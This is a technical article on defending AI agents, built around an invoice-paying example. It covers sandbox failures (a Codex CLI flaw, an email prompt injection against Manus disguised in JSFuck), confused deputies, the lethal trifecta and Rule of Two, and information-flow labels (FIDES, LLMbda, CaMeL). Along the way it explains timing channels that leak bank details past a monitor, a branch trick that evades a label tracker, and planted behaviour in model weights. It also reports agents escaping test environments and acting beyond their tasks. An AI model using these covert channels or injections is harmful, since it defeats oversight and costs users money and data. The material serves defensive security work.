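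The isolation adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. Consulting the deciding model raises the number of tokens processed by 17.7% in ordinary use and 33.6% under attack. The largest drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks when it must continue past effects that Kairos has held. On AgentDyn, under attack, it completed 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence.

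### How sandboxes fail

Kairos is too new to have much of a record, but other agents' sandboxes have already failed because they missed one of Anderson's requirements. Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent for the command line, ran commands in a sandbox that was supposed to allow changes only in the folder where the user had started the session. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could take that folder's location from a value the model had generated. A model that gave a different location could write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission.

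The mechanism was not tamper-proof. The sandbox may have enforced its boundary correctly, but the model could choose the boundary. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.39.0 by basing the boundary on where the user started the session. The flaw did not affect the separate restriction that disabled network access. During those months, the model was therefore inside the TCB for the file policy but outside it for the network policy.

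Manus, an agent that users can connect to their email, shows why actions have to be checked before they take effect. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email containing a hidden prompt. Manus began to follow the prompt, but a safeguard detected the danger and interrupted it. The researchers then tried disguising the prompt, and succeeded with JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript with very few distinct characters. In decoding the text, Manus ran it as a program on the server, and it warned the user only afterwards.

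The test program was harmless, the flaw can no longer be exploited, and TechRadar reports no escape from the environment where the agent ran. A sandbox around that environment could therefore have upheld its guarantees. But a warning issued after code from an email has run does not enforce a policy that such code must never run. The safeguard also depended on recognising dangerous text, whereas a monitor that blocked all code from email would not have needed to interpret JSFuck.

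Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small is the hardest to meet in current software. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime that checks an agent's permissions at each operation. Zhang acknowledges that its users must trust, among other things, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host's operating system, the human who approves requests and, if they switch it on, the graphical interface. In his main evaluation the runtime allowed no unauthorised effects in 119 cases, but he does not claim that it isolates programs as strongly as an operating-system kernel would. The runtime also performs a read-only inspection of a code repository before the usual permission check. Anderson warned about exemptions of this kind, and by his reasoning the inspection code is now part of the security mechanism.

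Kairos has a shorter list, though not necessarily a small one. Hempel and colleagues assume without proof that the monitor is small and tamper-proof, and their prototype relies on a virtual-machine manager, a general-purpose network proxy and the host's operating system. A mistake in any of these could invalidate the guarantees even if the model does nothing unusual.

OpenAI reported that agents under test in July 2026 had reached real systems from environments meant to isolate them. Hempel and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that agents can do damage far outside their tasks.

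### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor has limits, which the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out in 2000. Patrignani and Garg use his approach to represent a policy as a simple machine that changes state as it observes events. If the machine has no permitted move for an event, the program has violated the policy. Schneider argued that every policy expressible this way is a safety property, a statement that some bad sequence of events never happens.

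The company's rule about accounts fits this form because the bad event is a payment to an account outside the list, which the monitor can refuse. The rule "every valid invoice eventually gets paid" does not fit, because an unpaid invoice might still be paid later, so the monitor never observes a violation. A thirty-day deadline makes the violation observable, but the monitor still cannot prevent it by refusing actions. If the model returned only blank records, it would miss every deadline however strict the monitor was.

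Patrignani and Garg count correctness as a safety property in some cases, such as a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, where any wrong output is a bad event. A monitor could enforce that by calculating the right number itself. To enforce the rule about correct amounts in the same way, the payment service would need its own source for what the company owes, such as a purchase order. Isolation does not provide that source, and with only the model's record, the service could not detect that the model had read an invoice for 1,000 euros as 10,000.

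A monitor that can delay events is somewhat more powerful than one that must allow or stop them immediately. Hempel and colleagues rely on a later result about monitors that can suppress an event and reinsert it later, as Kairos does when it holds a change until the consequences have been observed. The delay gives Kairos more evidence but does not let it turn a bad program into a good one. Some secrecy policies also fall outside Schneider's class, including noninterference, which compares what would happen in different runs. Patrignani and Garg note that a stricter safety property can often be used instead.

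### Hidden channels

Hempel and colleagues exclude hidden channels from their guarantees and cite a 1973 note by Butler Lampson, who called this the confinement problem. A program that handles a secret may be able to leak it through effects that nobody designed to carry messages, for example by keeping the processor busy or idle in a pattern that another program can detect.

A monitor that must approve every message can still miss such a signal. Suppose an agent knows a supplier's British bank details, a six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number, and may fetch pages from an approved website that a thief can observe. The agent sends each request promptly to signal 0 or after a pause to signal 1. Fourteen digits allow 10^14 combinations, which is less than 2^47, so 47 ordinary requests are enough to transmit the details. The monitor can inspect the contents of all 47 and find nothing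 wrong. It could release requests only at fixed times, which would remove this signal but slow the agent's work, and the agent might still signal through its choice or order of pages.

Hidden channels mainly threaten secrecy. No pattern of delays can make the payment service pay an account that is not on its list, so the rule about accounts still holds for every possible model. The company's original design also protects its secrecy rule, even if some hidden channels are never found, because the model has no other supplier's details to send.

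## Limits on the model's permissions and the harm they still allow

A perfect boundary still lets through whatever the policy permits. The payment service now refuses any account not on its list, but the model still chooses which supplier to pay and how much. It could pay a stationery firm 90,000 euros for a box of envelopes without any component malfunctioning. The trust level of the whole system therefore depends on both what the model is permitted to do and how well the boundary enforces those limits.

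Under least privilege, the invoice reader should have only the permissions its task requires: reading one invoice and submitting one record. It doesn't need the company's bank login, the rest of the mailbox or last month's invoices. It may not even need to supply an account number. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, a guide from the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends keeping sensitive values away from the model and having conventional software look them up. If the model gives only the supplier's name and the payment service finds the account in its own list, the model can no longer send money to the wrong place by misreading an account number, though it still can by misreading the name.

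### The confused deputy

Permissions are especially risky when a program holds them for one purpose and a stranger can influence how it uses them. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story of this from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The operating system therefore let it write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

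The compiler worked as designed, writing to the file the user had named, and the operating system applied its rules correctly. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks in this way into using its own authority on their behalf.

A supplier may send a company an invoice but may not order a payment from its account. If the model reading the invoice holds the company's bank login, however, an instruction hidden there in white text can lead it to issue a payment order that looks to the bank like the company's own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a similar hypothetical case. A purchasing agent has broad access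 to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from an agent the organisation trusts.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would have its own token for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no token for that file to give the compiler. This works because the compiler's code reliably uses each token for its proper purpose. A model that held one token for paying suppliers and another for answering their emails might use either one for the wrong purpose because of a sentence in an invoice, so the software around the model has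 to control which tokens it receives.

This is roughly why David C, who calls language models "inherently confusable", concentrates on limiting the damage. To estimate it, he advises designers to imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online exchange between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

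NCC Group extends the rule by giving a model that reads several sources the trust level of their least trusted author. This weakest-link rule works better for setting a model's permissions than for grading a whole system. Under it, the invoice reader would have a supplier's privileges, so it could submit an invoice but not pay one. The company's design still gives it more than that, because its record leads to a payment without anyone else deciding to pay.

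### The most a hostile model could misdirect

Suppose the company limits each payment to 5,000 euros and the number of payments to 200 a day. Without the list of approved accounts, a fully hostile model could send 200 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 euros a day to a thief. The payment service has to enforce both limits itself, because if 200 were only the usual number of invoices, a hostile model could produce 2,000 records.

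If invoices average 1,000 euros, an ordinary day's payments come to 200,000, so the company could set a daily cap of 250,000 without often delaying genuine payments. The table adds one limit at a time.

| Limits in force | Most that could go astray in a day | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros per payment, 200 payments | 1,000,000 euros | Anyone |
| Also a daily cap of 250,000 euros | 250,000 euros | Anyone |
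| Also no accounts outside the approved list | 250,000 euros | The 400 suppliers |
| Also one payment per supplier per day | 250,000 euros | The suppliers, up to 5,000 euros each |

Barring new accounts doesn't reduce the total that could be stolen, but it prevents an outside thief from getting any of it, and the company knows who has its money. Without the last limit, which caps each supplier's share at 5,000, a dishonest supplier could still take the whole 250,000. The ban also has to cover changes to existing entries, or an outside thief could send a letter with false new bank details for a supplier.

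These limits create work for a clerk, who has to handle any invoice above 5,000 euros. A hostile model could also use up the daily cap on false payments, leaving genuine suppliers unpaid.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers two terms for such calculations. The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible when the controls are working. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst outcome an agent can produce before another person or system has to make an independent decision. If a clerk compares the bank statement with the purchase orders every evening and stops the system when they disagree, the maximum completed effect is one day's losses. If the clerk does this only every fifth working day, the maximum rises to 1,250,000 euros, even with the daily cap.

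The bound is 250,000 euros a day however likely a loss is, so it is the same for a model that never makes a mistake as for one that a thief controls. If the model made only its one honest mistake every five days, the payment limit would keep the average loss to at most 1,000 euros a day. The company can use the bound to judge whether it could survive the worst day.

There is little evidence for estimating a probability of attack between these extremes. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These results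 would not have changed the company's bound.

A limit in euros also does not cover non-financial harm. In OpenAI's invoice example, an agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but even with no attacker involved, renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a real case that ABC News reported that August, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. A spending limit would not have prevented either action, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

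### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Caps work for limiting financial losses because those add up payment by payment, but a single message can leak a secret. The best-known rules for protecting data therefore restrict which permissions an agent may combine. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data. Later that year, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadened two of them.

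| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access to private data | B: it can access sensitive systems or private data |
| Ability to communicate externally in a way that could steal the data | C: it can change state or communicate externally |

In the trifecta, the attacker uses text the model reads to give it instructions, the private data is what he wants to steal, and outside communication lets him receive it. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. GitHub's official connector for language models originally had all three. It could read private code as well as public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes where an attacker would see them.

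Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had attacked in this way. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But users can recreate the vulnerability by combining a tool that reads email, one that opens private files and one that makes web requests, and no single vendor can stop them. Blocking every route is also difficult. Willison counts any web request as a possible channel, even one that loads an image, and hidden channels may remain.

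Removing access to private data prevents any possible model from leaking it, and removing every outbound channel prevents the model from leaking anything. Removing untrusted content gives a weaker guarantee, because it only stops attackers who work through that content. A model with a planted behaviour could still send out secrets on a date its maker chose, and a model without one could email a file to the wrong customer by mistake.

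As Willison points out, the trifecta covers only data theft. The original invoice reader sees one invoice at a time and has no other private data, so it does not meet all three conditions, but a thief could still use it to take the company's money if it were connected to the bare payment service. Meta's version covers that case by adding sensitive systems and changes of state. Meta argues that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session. If a task needs all three at once, the agent should not work autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

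Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer could remove A (untrusted input) by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B (access to private data) by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer could remove C (the ability to communicate externally) by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch to a different pair of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and open internal records later, if it loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens them.

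Each version of the assistant can still do harm. An assistant that reads mail only from trusted senders might delete the wrong message, or obey an instruction from a friend's hijacked account. One that cannot send mail to strangers can still give its owner a false summary. Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege, and acknowledges that it does not address agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in their answers. Meta also warns that users may approve a request without reading it.

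Willison liked the Rule of Two but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input combined with the power to change things. He argued that an agent with that pair can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only systems that do not matter to its user's security, such as those inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

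Ayzenberg's reply answers most of the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what the developer considers sensitive. It also measures importance by the consequences for the user. An agent that posts fake reviews from a throwaway account may harm the businesses it reviews without touching anything its user cares about.

On Ayzenberg's reading, the invoice system has all three properties, because strangers write the invoices, the payment service is a sensitive system, and a payment changes that system's state. Meta would therefore require supervision. The list of accounts and the caps limit the loss but cannot ensure that the amount is correct.

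### Permissions for open-ended tasks

The invoice company can set narrow permissions because it knows what tasks the model will do. The same is broadly true of a phone app. Its developer writes it for a fixed set of tasks and requests permissions when the user installs it, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such fixed program, since its task is whatever the user types next.

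In one example, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers share code and track problems, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user gave the task. Even this policy controls only where the agent writes, so an agent that had read a hostile comment on the issue could still post an insult there.

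Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The agent now needs to read the whole discussion and no longer needs to write. The software could clear the agent's context (the text the model is working from) and derive a new policy from the new request alone. That is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned. If the software keeps the context, the new policy may depend on text that strangers wrote. Suppose someone has written in issue 745 that it depends on another issue. A helpful agent would read both issues, but an attacker could write a similar remark to send the agent to a page he controls.

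Browser agents are harder to restrict because they act through clicks and keystrokes. Rules about clicks are little use when the same click can open a menu or delete a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the web requests that clicks produce, using information from the website's developers. Someone still has to turn the user's instructions into those rules. If a language model does that, it joins the TCB, because the sandbox will enforce a mistaken policy as strictly as a correct one. Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages precise enough for software to work out how each new permission changes an agent's overall power, and regard this as a problem for future research.

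There is a good case for accepting broad permissions. People use agents largely so they do not have to foresee every step, and Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that more access can improve an agent's performance. Kairos was also far more useful when it did not refuse every doubtful effect. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some of the most sought-after uses, such as background work, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

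Supervision can also cost more than the mistakes it prevents. If a clerk spent five minutes checking each of the company's 200 daily invoices, that would take almost 17 hours a day, more than two full-time jobs. If mistakes cost 100 euros on average and happened once every five days, they would cost 20 euros a day. The company would be sensible to let the model handle routine invoices unchecked, as long as the company could also afford the worst case.

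Giving a model broad freedom to act is easier to justify when little is at stake. Willison often lets programming agents operate a web browser that has no access to his logged-in accounts. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a similar logged-out mode. For work inside a user's accounts, OpenAI's security chief recommended narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, rather than a broad request to review the user's email and do whatever is necessary.

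Official advice is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which seems to rule out paying invoices. OpenAI, which sells agents, would let an agent process routine invoices if it had authority only for that task and any new commitment needed separate approval. David C leaves the decision to the system's owner, but advises that if the remaining risk is too great for the system's security, the job may not suit a language model.

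## Labels that follow untrusted data through the system

A permission does not change with what the model reads. The invoice company might want an assistant to pay an account that its finance director typed in but not one that a stranger printed on an invoice, and a general permission to make payments allows both. Information-flow control instead restricts actions according to the source of the data they use. Each value carries an integrity label that records how trusted its sources are, and conventional software checks the label before an action takes effect.

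These labels follow the weakest-link rule, so anything a model computes from an untrusted invoice is untrusted. The rule suits single values better than whole systems, because a barrier can keep a bad component away from the part of a system that matters. Once an untrusted number is included in a total, however, whoever chose the number can make the total any value they like.

### Biba's two policies and Denning's lattice

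Kenneth Biba described several integrity policies in a 1977 report. Under his strict policy, a process may not read data less trusted than itself or write to anything more trusted. Under his low-water-mark policy, a process may read any data, but its own trust level then falls to that of the least trusted data it has read.

The strict policy would stop the invoice system almost at once. A model running at the company's trust level could not open an invoice, and one running at the supplier's level could open it but not write to the payment service. Under the low-water-mark policy, the model starts at the company's level, drops to the supplier's when it opens the invoice, and passes that lower level on to everything it writes afterwards. It still can't order a payment, but it can use the invoice to draft a summary for a clerk. Shkolnikov builds on the low-water-mark policy for this reason.

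Secrecy runs in the opposite direction. A report that combines a public price list with a secret contract is secret, so the result takes the highest secrecy level among its inputs, where for integrity it takes the lowest trust level. In 1976 Dorothy Denning gave a single structure that fits both, the lattice. It is a set of labels with an order, ⊑, in which ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that information may flow from ℓ₁ to ℓ₂. Public information may flow into a secret file, and trusted information into an untrusted one, but neither may flow back. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. The rule for a value computed from x and y is then

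label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES that uses pairs of such labels, one for integrity and one for secrecy. A label can also be a set of people, either those allowed to read a document or those who could have influenced it. Combining documents shrinks the first set and enlarges the second. Suppose an employee writes a memo comparing the company's contracts with suppliers A and B. Only the company and A are allowed to read the first contract, and only the company and B are allowed to read the second, so only the company is allowed to read the memo. All three could have influenced its contents.

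### One invoice and its labels

The table follows these labels through the invoice system, up to the moment when the record reaches the payment service.

| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's standing instructions | Trusted | Anyone |
| The invoice | Untrusted | The company and that supplier |
| Everything the model has in front of it | Untrusted | The company and that supplier |
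| The record: name, amount, account number | Untrusted | The company and that supplier |

The payment service accepts only trusted account numbers. The number in the record is untrusted, so the service rejects it without comparing it with anything, whether or not the model followed the white text. This policy also stops a thief who sends a forged invoice without any white text.

It also stops the honest suppliers' invoices, all 200 a day. The model's whole output takes the join of the labels on everything it read, because nobody can tell which words of the input influenced which words of the output. Costa and colleagues mention research that narrows the sources to a smaller set of messages that yields a similar answer, but they leave it out of FIDES. Looking up the account in the approved list doesn't help by itself, because although the list is trusted, the name used for the lookup came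 from the invoice, and a dishonest supplier could have written a competitor's name. To pay anyone, the company has to endorse the result, which means deliberately raising its label.

Labels are more useful where nobody can write a list in advance. If the finance director asks an assistant to send 300 euros to an account number she has typed in, the number carries a trusted label because it came from her, and a check on the label allows the payment even though the number is on no list. The same check would block the payment if the assistant had found the number on a web page.

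### Labels for the model itself

Every output also depends on the model's weights, which the table leaves out. Costa and colleagues assume that the model, its standing instructions and its tool descriptions are trusted and public. Under Denning's rule, the model can be labelled public only if its training data was public.

Suppose the company trains its model further on its contracts with all 400 suppliers. The weights are then computed from 400 secret contracts, so only someone who may read every contract, which means only the company's own staff, may read the weights or anything the model writes. The model could draft internal notes, but it could not write a payment reference for any supplier, even in a session that contained nothing confidential. If the company puts one contract in the prompt instead, only that conversation takes on the contract's label, and the next one starts without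 it.

Applied to integrity, the rule makes a typical language model's weights untrusted, because strangers wrote most of the text it learned from. Every reply the model gives is then untrusted too, even a reply to a trusted instruction, so the system would never allow an action it proposed. A designer who treats the weights as trusted is in effect making one large endorsement before the system starts. A model with a planted account number could then produce that number in a conversation containing only trusted text, and the number would carry a trusted label. Labels of this kind therefore protect much less against earlier tampering with the model than against untrusted text it reads while it works.

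### Noninterference

The property that labels are supposed to deliver is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. In their terms, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see. To state it for integrity, let S(t, u) be the trusted outputs of a system with trusted inputs t and untrusted inputs u. The system satisfies noninterference if

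S(t, u) = S(t, u′) for all t, u and u′.

The version for secrecy has the same form. If P(p, s) is what the public can see when the public inputs are p and the secrets are s, then

P(p, s) = P(p, s′) for all p, s and s′.

Noninterference is a very strong requirement. If payments count as trusted outputs, the company must make exactly the same payments on two days that differ only in the invoices it receives, so the system could not process invoices. The rule about approved accounts is much weaker, since payments may differ as long as each goes to a listed account. Noninterference suits narrower requirements, such as that the text of an invoice should never change the approved list or the payment limits, and that one supplier's prices should never change what another supplier receives.

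### A leak through a branch that never runs

A program can track labels carefully as it runs and still violate noninterference. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show how in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, using a flaw they found in CaMeL, a system in which one model plans and another reads untrusted data. Their example adapts a program that J. S. Fenton described in 1974.

An attacker wants to know whether a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold. If the program sent the email inside a test of the balance, the tracker would block it, because whether the email was sent would depend on secret data. The program instead uses two variables, "tmp" and "rich", which both start out true and public.

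| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the threshold, set tmp to false | tmp is false and secret | Skipped: tmp stays true and public |
| If tmp is true, set rich to false | Skipped: rich stays true and public | rich is false and public |
| If rich is true, email the attacker | The email goes out | No email |

The tracker raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable after checking a secret. When the balance is high, the program leaves "rich" unchanged because of the secret, so the tracker has no assignment to mark. The last test therefore reads a public variable in both cases, and the tracker permits an email that goes out exactly when the balance is above the threshold. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs, as the definition of noninterference does.

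### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues published LLMbda, a very small programming language for agents, in February 2026 and revised it in July. They designed it so that they could prove noninterference for every program written in it. Each conversation with the model has a label, which is the join of the labels on all the messages the program has sent. The model's reply gets the same label, since any earlier message may have influenced it.

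A program can also clear a conversation or fork it, which makes a temporary copy. An invoice program could open a fork, clear it, show the model the invoice there and then discard the fork. The record that came back would still be untrusted, but the main conversation would not be.

To prevent leaks like the one above, LLMbda stops a run when a decision that depends on a secret is about to change something public. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. LLMbda stops the run at the second message if the secret is true, and otherwise the run finishes normally.

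Anyone who can see whether the run finished still learns the secret. Garby and colleagues' theorem allows this because it is "termination-insensitive", meaning that a secret may affect whether a program finishes but must not otherwise affect what the public sees. One leaked bit may be harmless, but CaMeL's label tracker ran inside an ordinary retry loop that it did not track, so an attacker could collect a new bit from each blocked attempt. Leaking a supplier's fourteen-digit bank details would again take 47 attempts. Garby and colleagues put their own agent's retry loop inside LLMbda. However, the theorem covers only a single run, so a clerk who restarted the agent every time it stopped could unknowingly recreate the problem.

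A language model adds a further difficulty, because the same program can give different results on different runs even when the secrets are the same. The theorem therefore compares probabilities. Take two starting points that look identical to some observer, and let μ and ν give the probability of each result that the observer might see. If a run can fail to finish, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that μ and ν are compatible, meaning that there is a single ω with

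μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω, and a total probability of at most 1.

Suppose a program prints "yes" half the time and "no" half the time with one secret, and with another it prints "yes" half the time and otherwise never finishes. The two behaviors are compatible because an ω of 50% "yes" and 50% "no" covers both. The runs that never finish could have printed "no" if they had finished. Now suppose the program always finishes, and prints "yes" 90% of the time with one secret and 20% with the other, and "no" otherwise. Then ω would need at least 90% for "yes" and 80% for "no", which add up to more than 100%, so the theorem rules this program out.

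If a program always finishes, compatibility means that μ and ν are equal and nothing leaks. Garby and colleagues prove that if it might not finish, the statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each result) is at most the average chance of not finishing. In the first example, the distance and the average chance are both 25%.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The theorem covers code that a model writes while the agent is running, and the proofs are about the same interpreter that calls the model. The researchers acknowledge that they represent all tools and data sources inside the language, whereas a real agent uses outside services. Someone also has to label those sources correctly. Because both runs in the comparison use the same model, the theorem does not cover secrets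 already in its weights.

LLMbda has an explicit command for endorsement, which raises a value's integrity label. A second theorem is that endorsement can't weaken the guarantee about secrets, however often a program does it and whatever the attacker puts in the untrusted inputs.

### Two successful attacks in 1,296

Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to write an agent called Randori. It asks a model to write a plan as code, practises the plan on made-up data until it runs without errors, and only then runs it on the real accounts. They tested Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks that Hempel and colleagues also used for Kairos. They paired each of the 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran every pair three times with each of three models. The attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs.

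This result overstates how much the labels helped. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment in a plan for summarising transactions. Those pairs account for 873 of the runs. The other 423 runs, from the remaining 47 pairs, are a better test of the labels, and they include both successful attacks. But 47 pairs is a small sample, and Garby and colleagues calculate that even a perfect score on them would show only that the resistance rate is at least 92.4%.

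Both successful attacks came from the same pair, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan had endorsed whatever the file contained, so the system allowed the payment. When Garby and colleagues removed the agent's ability to endorse data, this attack failed, but the agent could no longer do the task even when the file was unaltered. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

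The invoice company's whole business is also to read documents and pay the amounts stated in them. It would have to endorse 200 such documents a day, so it should not be very reassured by the other 1,294 runs.

### FIDES

FIDES gives a weaker guarantee than LLMbda but is closer to everyday use. In May, Microsoft (2026) added it as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The version that Costa and colleagues describe checks two policies before a tool runs. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the model chose it in a trusted context, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. The second policy limits what a prompt injection can leak but does not prevent the injection.

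Costa and colleagues prove that this agent satisfies a property called explicit secrecy, which means that running any fixed sequence of tool calls from two starting states that differ only in their secrets leaves the public data the same in both. The guarantee does not cover how the agent chose that sequence. For example, an agent could read a confidential contract and then send a routine reminder to supplier A if the price is high, or to supplier B if it is low. This agent satisfies explicit secrecy but still tells both suppliers something about the price.

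Costa and colleagues' proof allows any tools but assumes a fixed cycle of asking the model, calling a tool and asking again. It also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The property they prove is weaker than noninterference, which they rejected as too restrictive because it would come close to forbidding any public action after the agent had read a secret. Garby and colleagues describe the result as a noninterference theorem for one particular agent loop, which is right about the loop but overstates the property.

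Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo, mostly with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent without label checks, 152 injections succeeded. With the checks on, none succeeded against any agent, by their own count. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which they discounted after inspecting the cases by hand. Their reasons for discounting such cases included that a policy had permitted the action or that the attack had changed only some text.

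The score of zero is less surprising because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the collection used it. The experiment therefore shows that correct labels stop these attacks, but not how well a company would label its own data without knowing the attacks in advance. Whatever assigns the labels is part of the trusted computing base. If a company's software marked the body of a malicious email as trusted because the sender's address looked familiar, every later check would work as designed and still let the attack through.

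### Composable Trust for Language Models

In Shkolnikov's system, each piece of text arrives on a channel with a fixed trust level, which he calls a ring. In descending order the rings are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and results from the web and other tools. Conventional code, which he calls the monitor, maintains five invariants:

1. A value computed from several inputs takes the lowest ring among them.
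2. A ring can rise only by means of a separate authorisation that no text can forge.
3. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it meet a set threshold.
4. Every stored value keeps its ring, so passing data through an intermediate step does not clean it.
5. The task itself comes from the highest ring present.

There are only a few rings, so Shkolnikov could use a computer to check every combination up to a certain size. In none of the 8,729 combinations did untrusted text authorise an action or change the task. The result extends to longer chains because taking a minimum can never raise a trust level. The proof does not depend on the model, so it would hold even if the supplier had trained the model to evade the defences.

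How much the company would gain depends on which inputs the designer counts as "controlling". If the account number is one of them, the monitor refuses an untrusted number, as in the trace above. But if the operator's instruction is to pay each invoice, and the designer treats the account number only as content for that instruction to process, the thief's number could go through without breaking any of the five invariants.

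The proof also does not cover the text of the answer. To protect that text, Shkolnikov has the model rewrite each lower-ring text as plain statements of fact without commands, then marks each piece with its ring. He tested this with Gemma 4 26B, a model that anyone can download. With the defence, the system resisted 94% of injected instructions, up from 27%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%. When a second model searched for weaknesses in the defence, the resistance rate fell to 87%, though with only 30 scenarios the true rate could be anywhere between 70% and 95%. In one failure, the operator asked for a summary of how two characters were related and received a haiku instead.

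A haiku does no damage, but in the invoice system the model's text is the record, and a wrong amount could cost the company money. The company can rely on the proof for a policy about who may order a payment, but it has only the 87% success rate for the rule about correct amounts.

### How far labels spread

A label that records untrusted influence can only move one way unless somebody intervenes. An agent that opens one untrusted email early in a session has an untrusted conversation from then on, and may take no important action until someone clears it. Costa and colleagues measured the effect by adding label checks to an ordinary agent and counting the tasks it could still complete when nobody was attacking it:

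| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent could no longer complete almost four fifths of its Slack tasks. Its results on travel tasks hardly changed, because the policies let most of the travel tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as no secret leaked.

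FIDES recovers some of the loss by keeping untrusted results out of the conversation. It stores them in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. For example, the model can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, by requesting the emails and then telling the messaging tool to send the variable's contents. This doesn't work for tasks where the model has to read the data to decide what to do next. GPT-4o also used the variables poorly, sometimes confusing their names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

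Hiding untrusted data can lead a model to act on incomplete information. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it noticed a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, which outsiders can write, but left the amounts and dates visible. The model decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. No policy forbade this, because the model had relied only on trusted values.

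Secrecy labels spread in a similar way. If an agent read contracts from ten suppliers in one conversation, it could no longer write to any of them, because no supplier is allowed to read the others' contracts.

### Endorsement by counting bits

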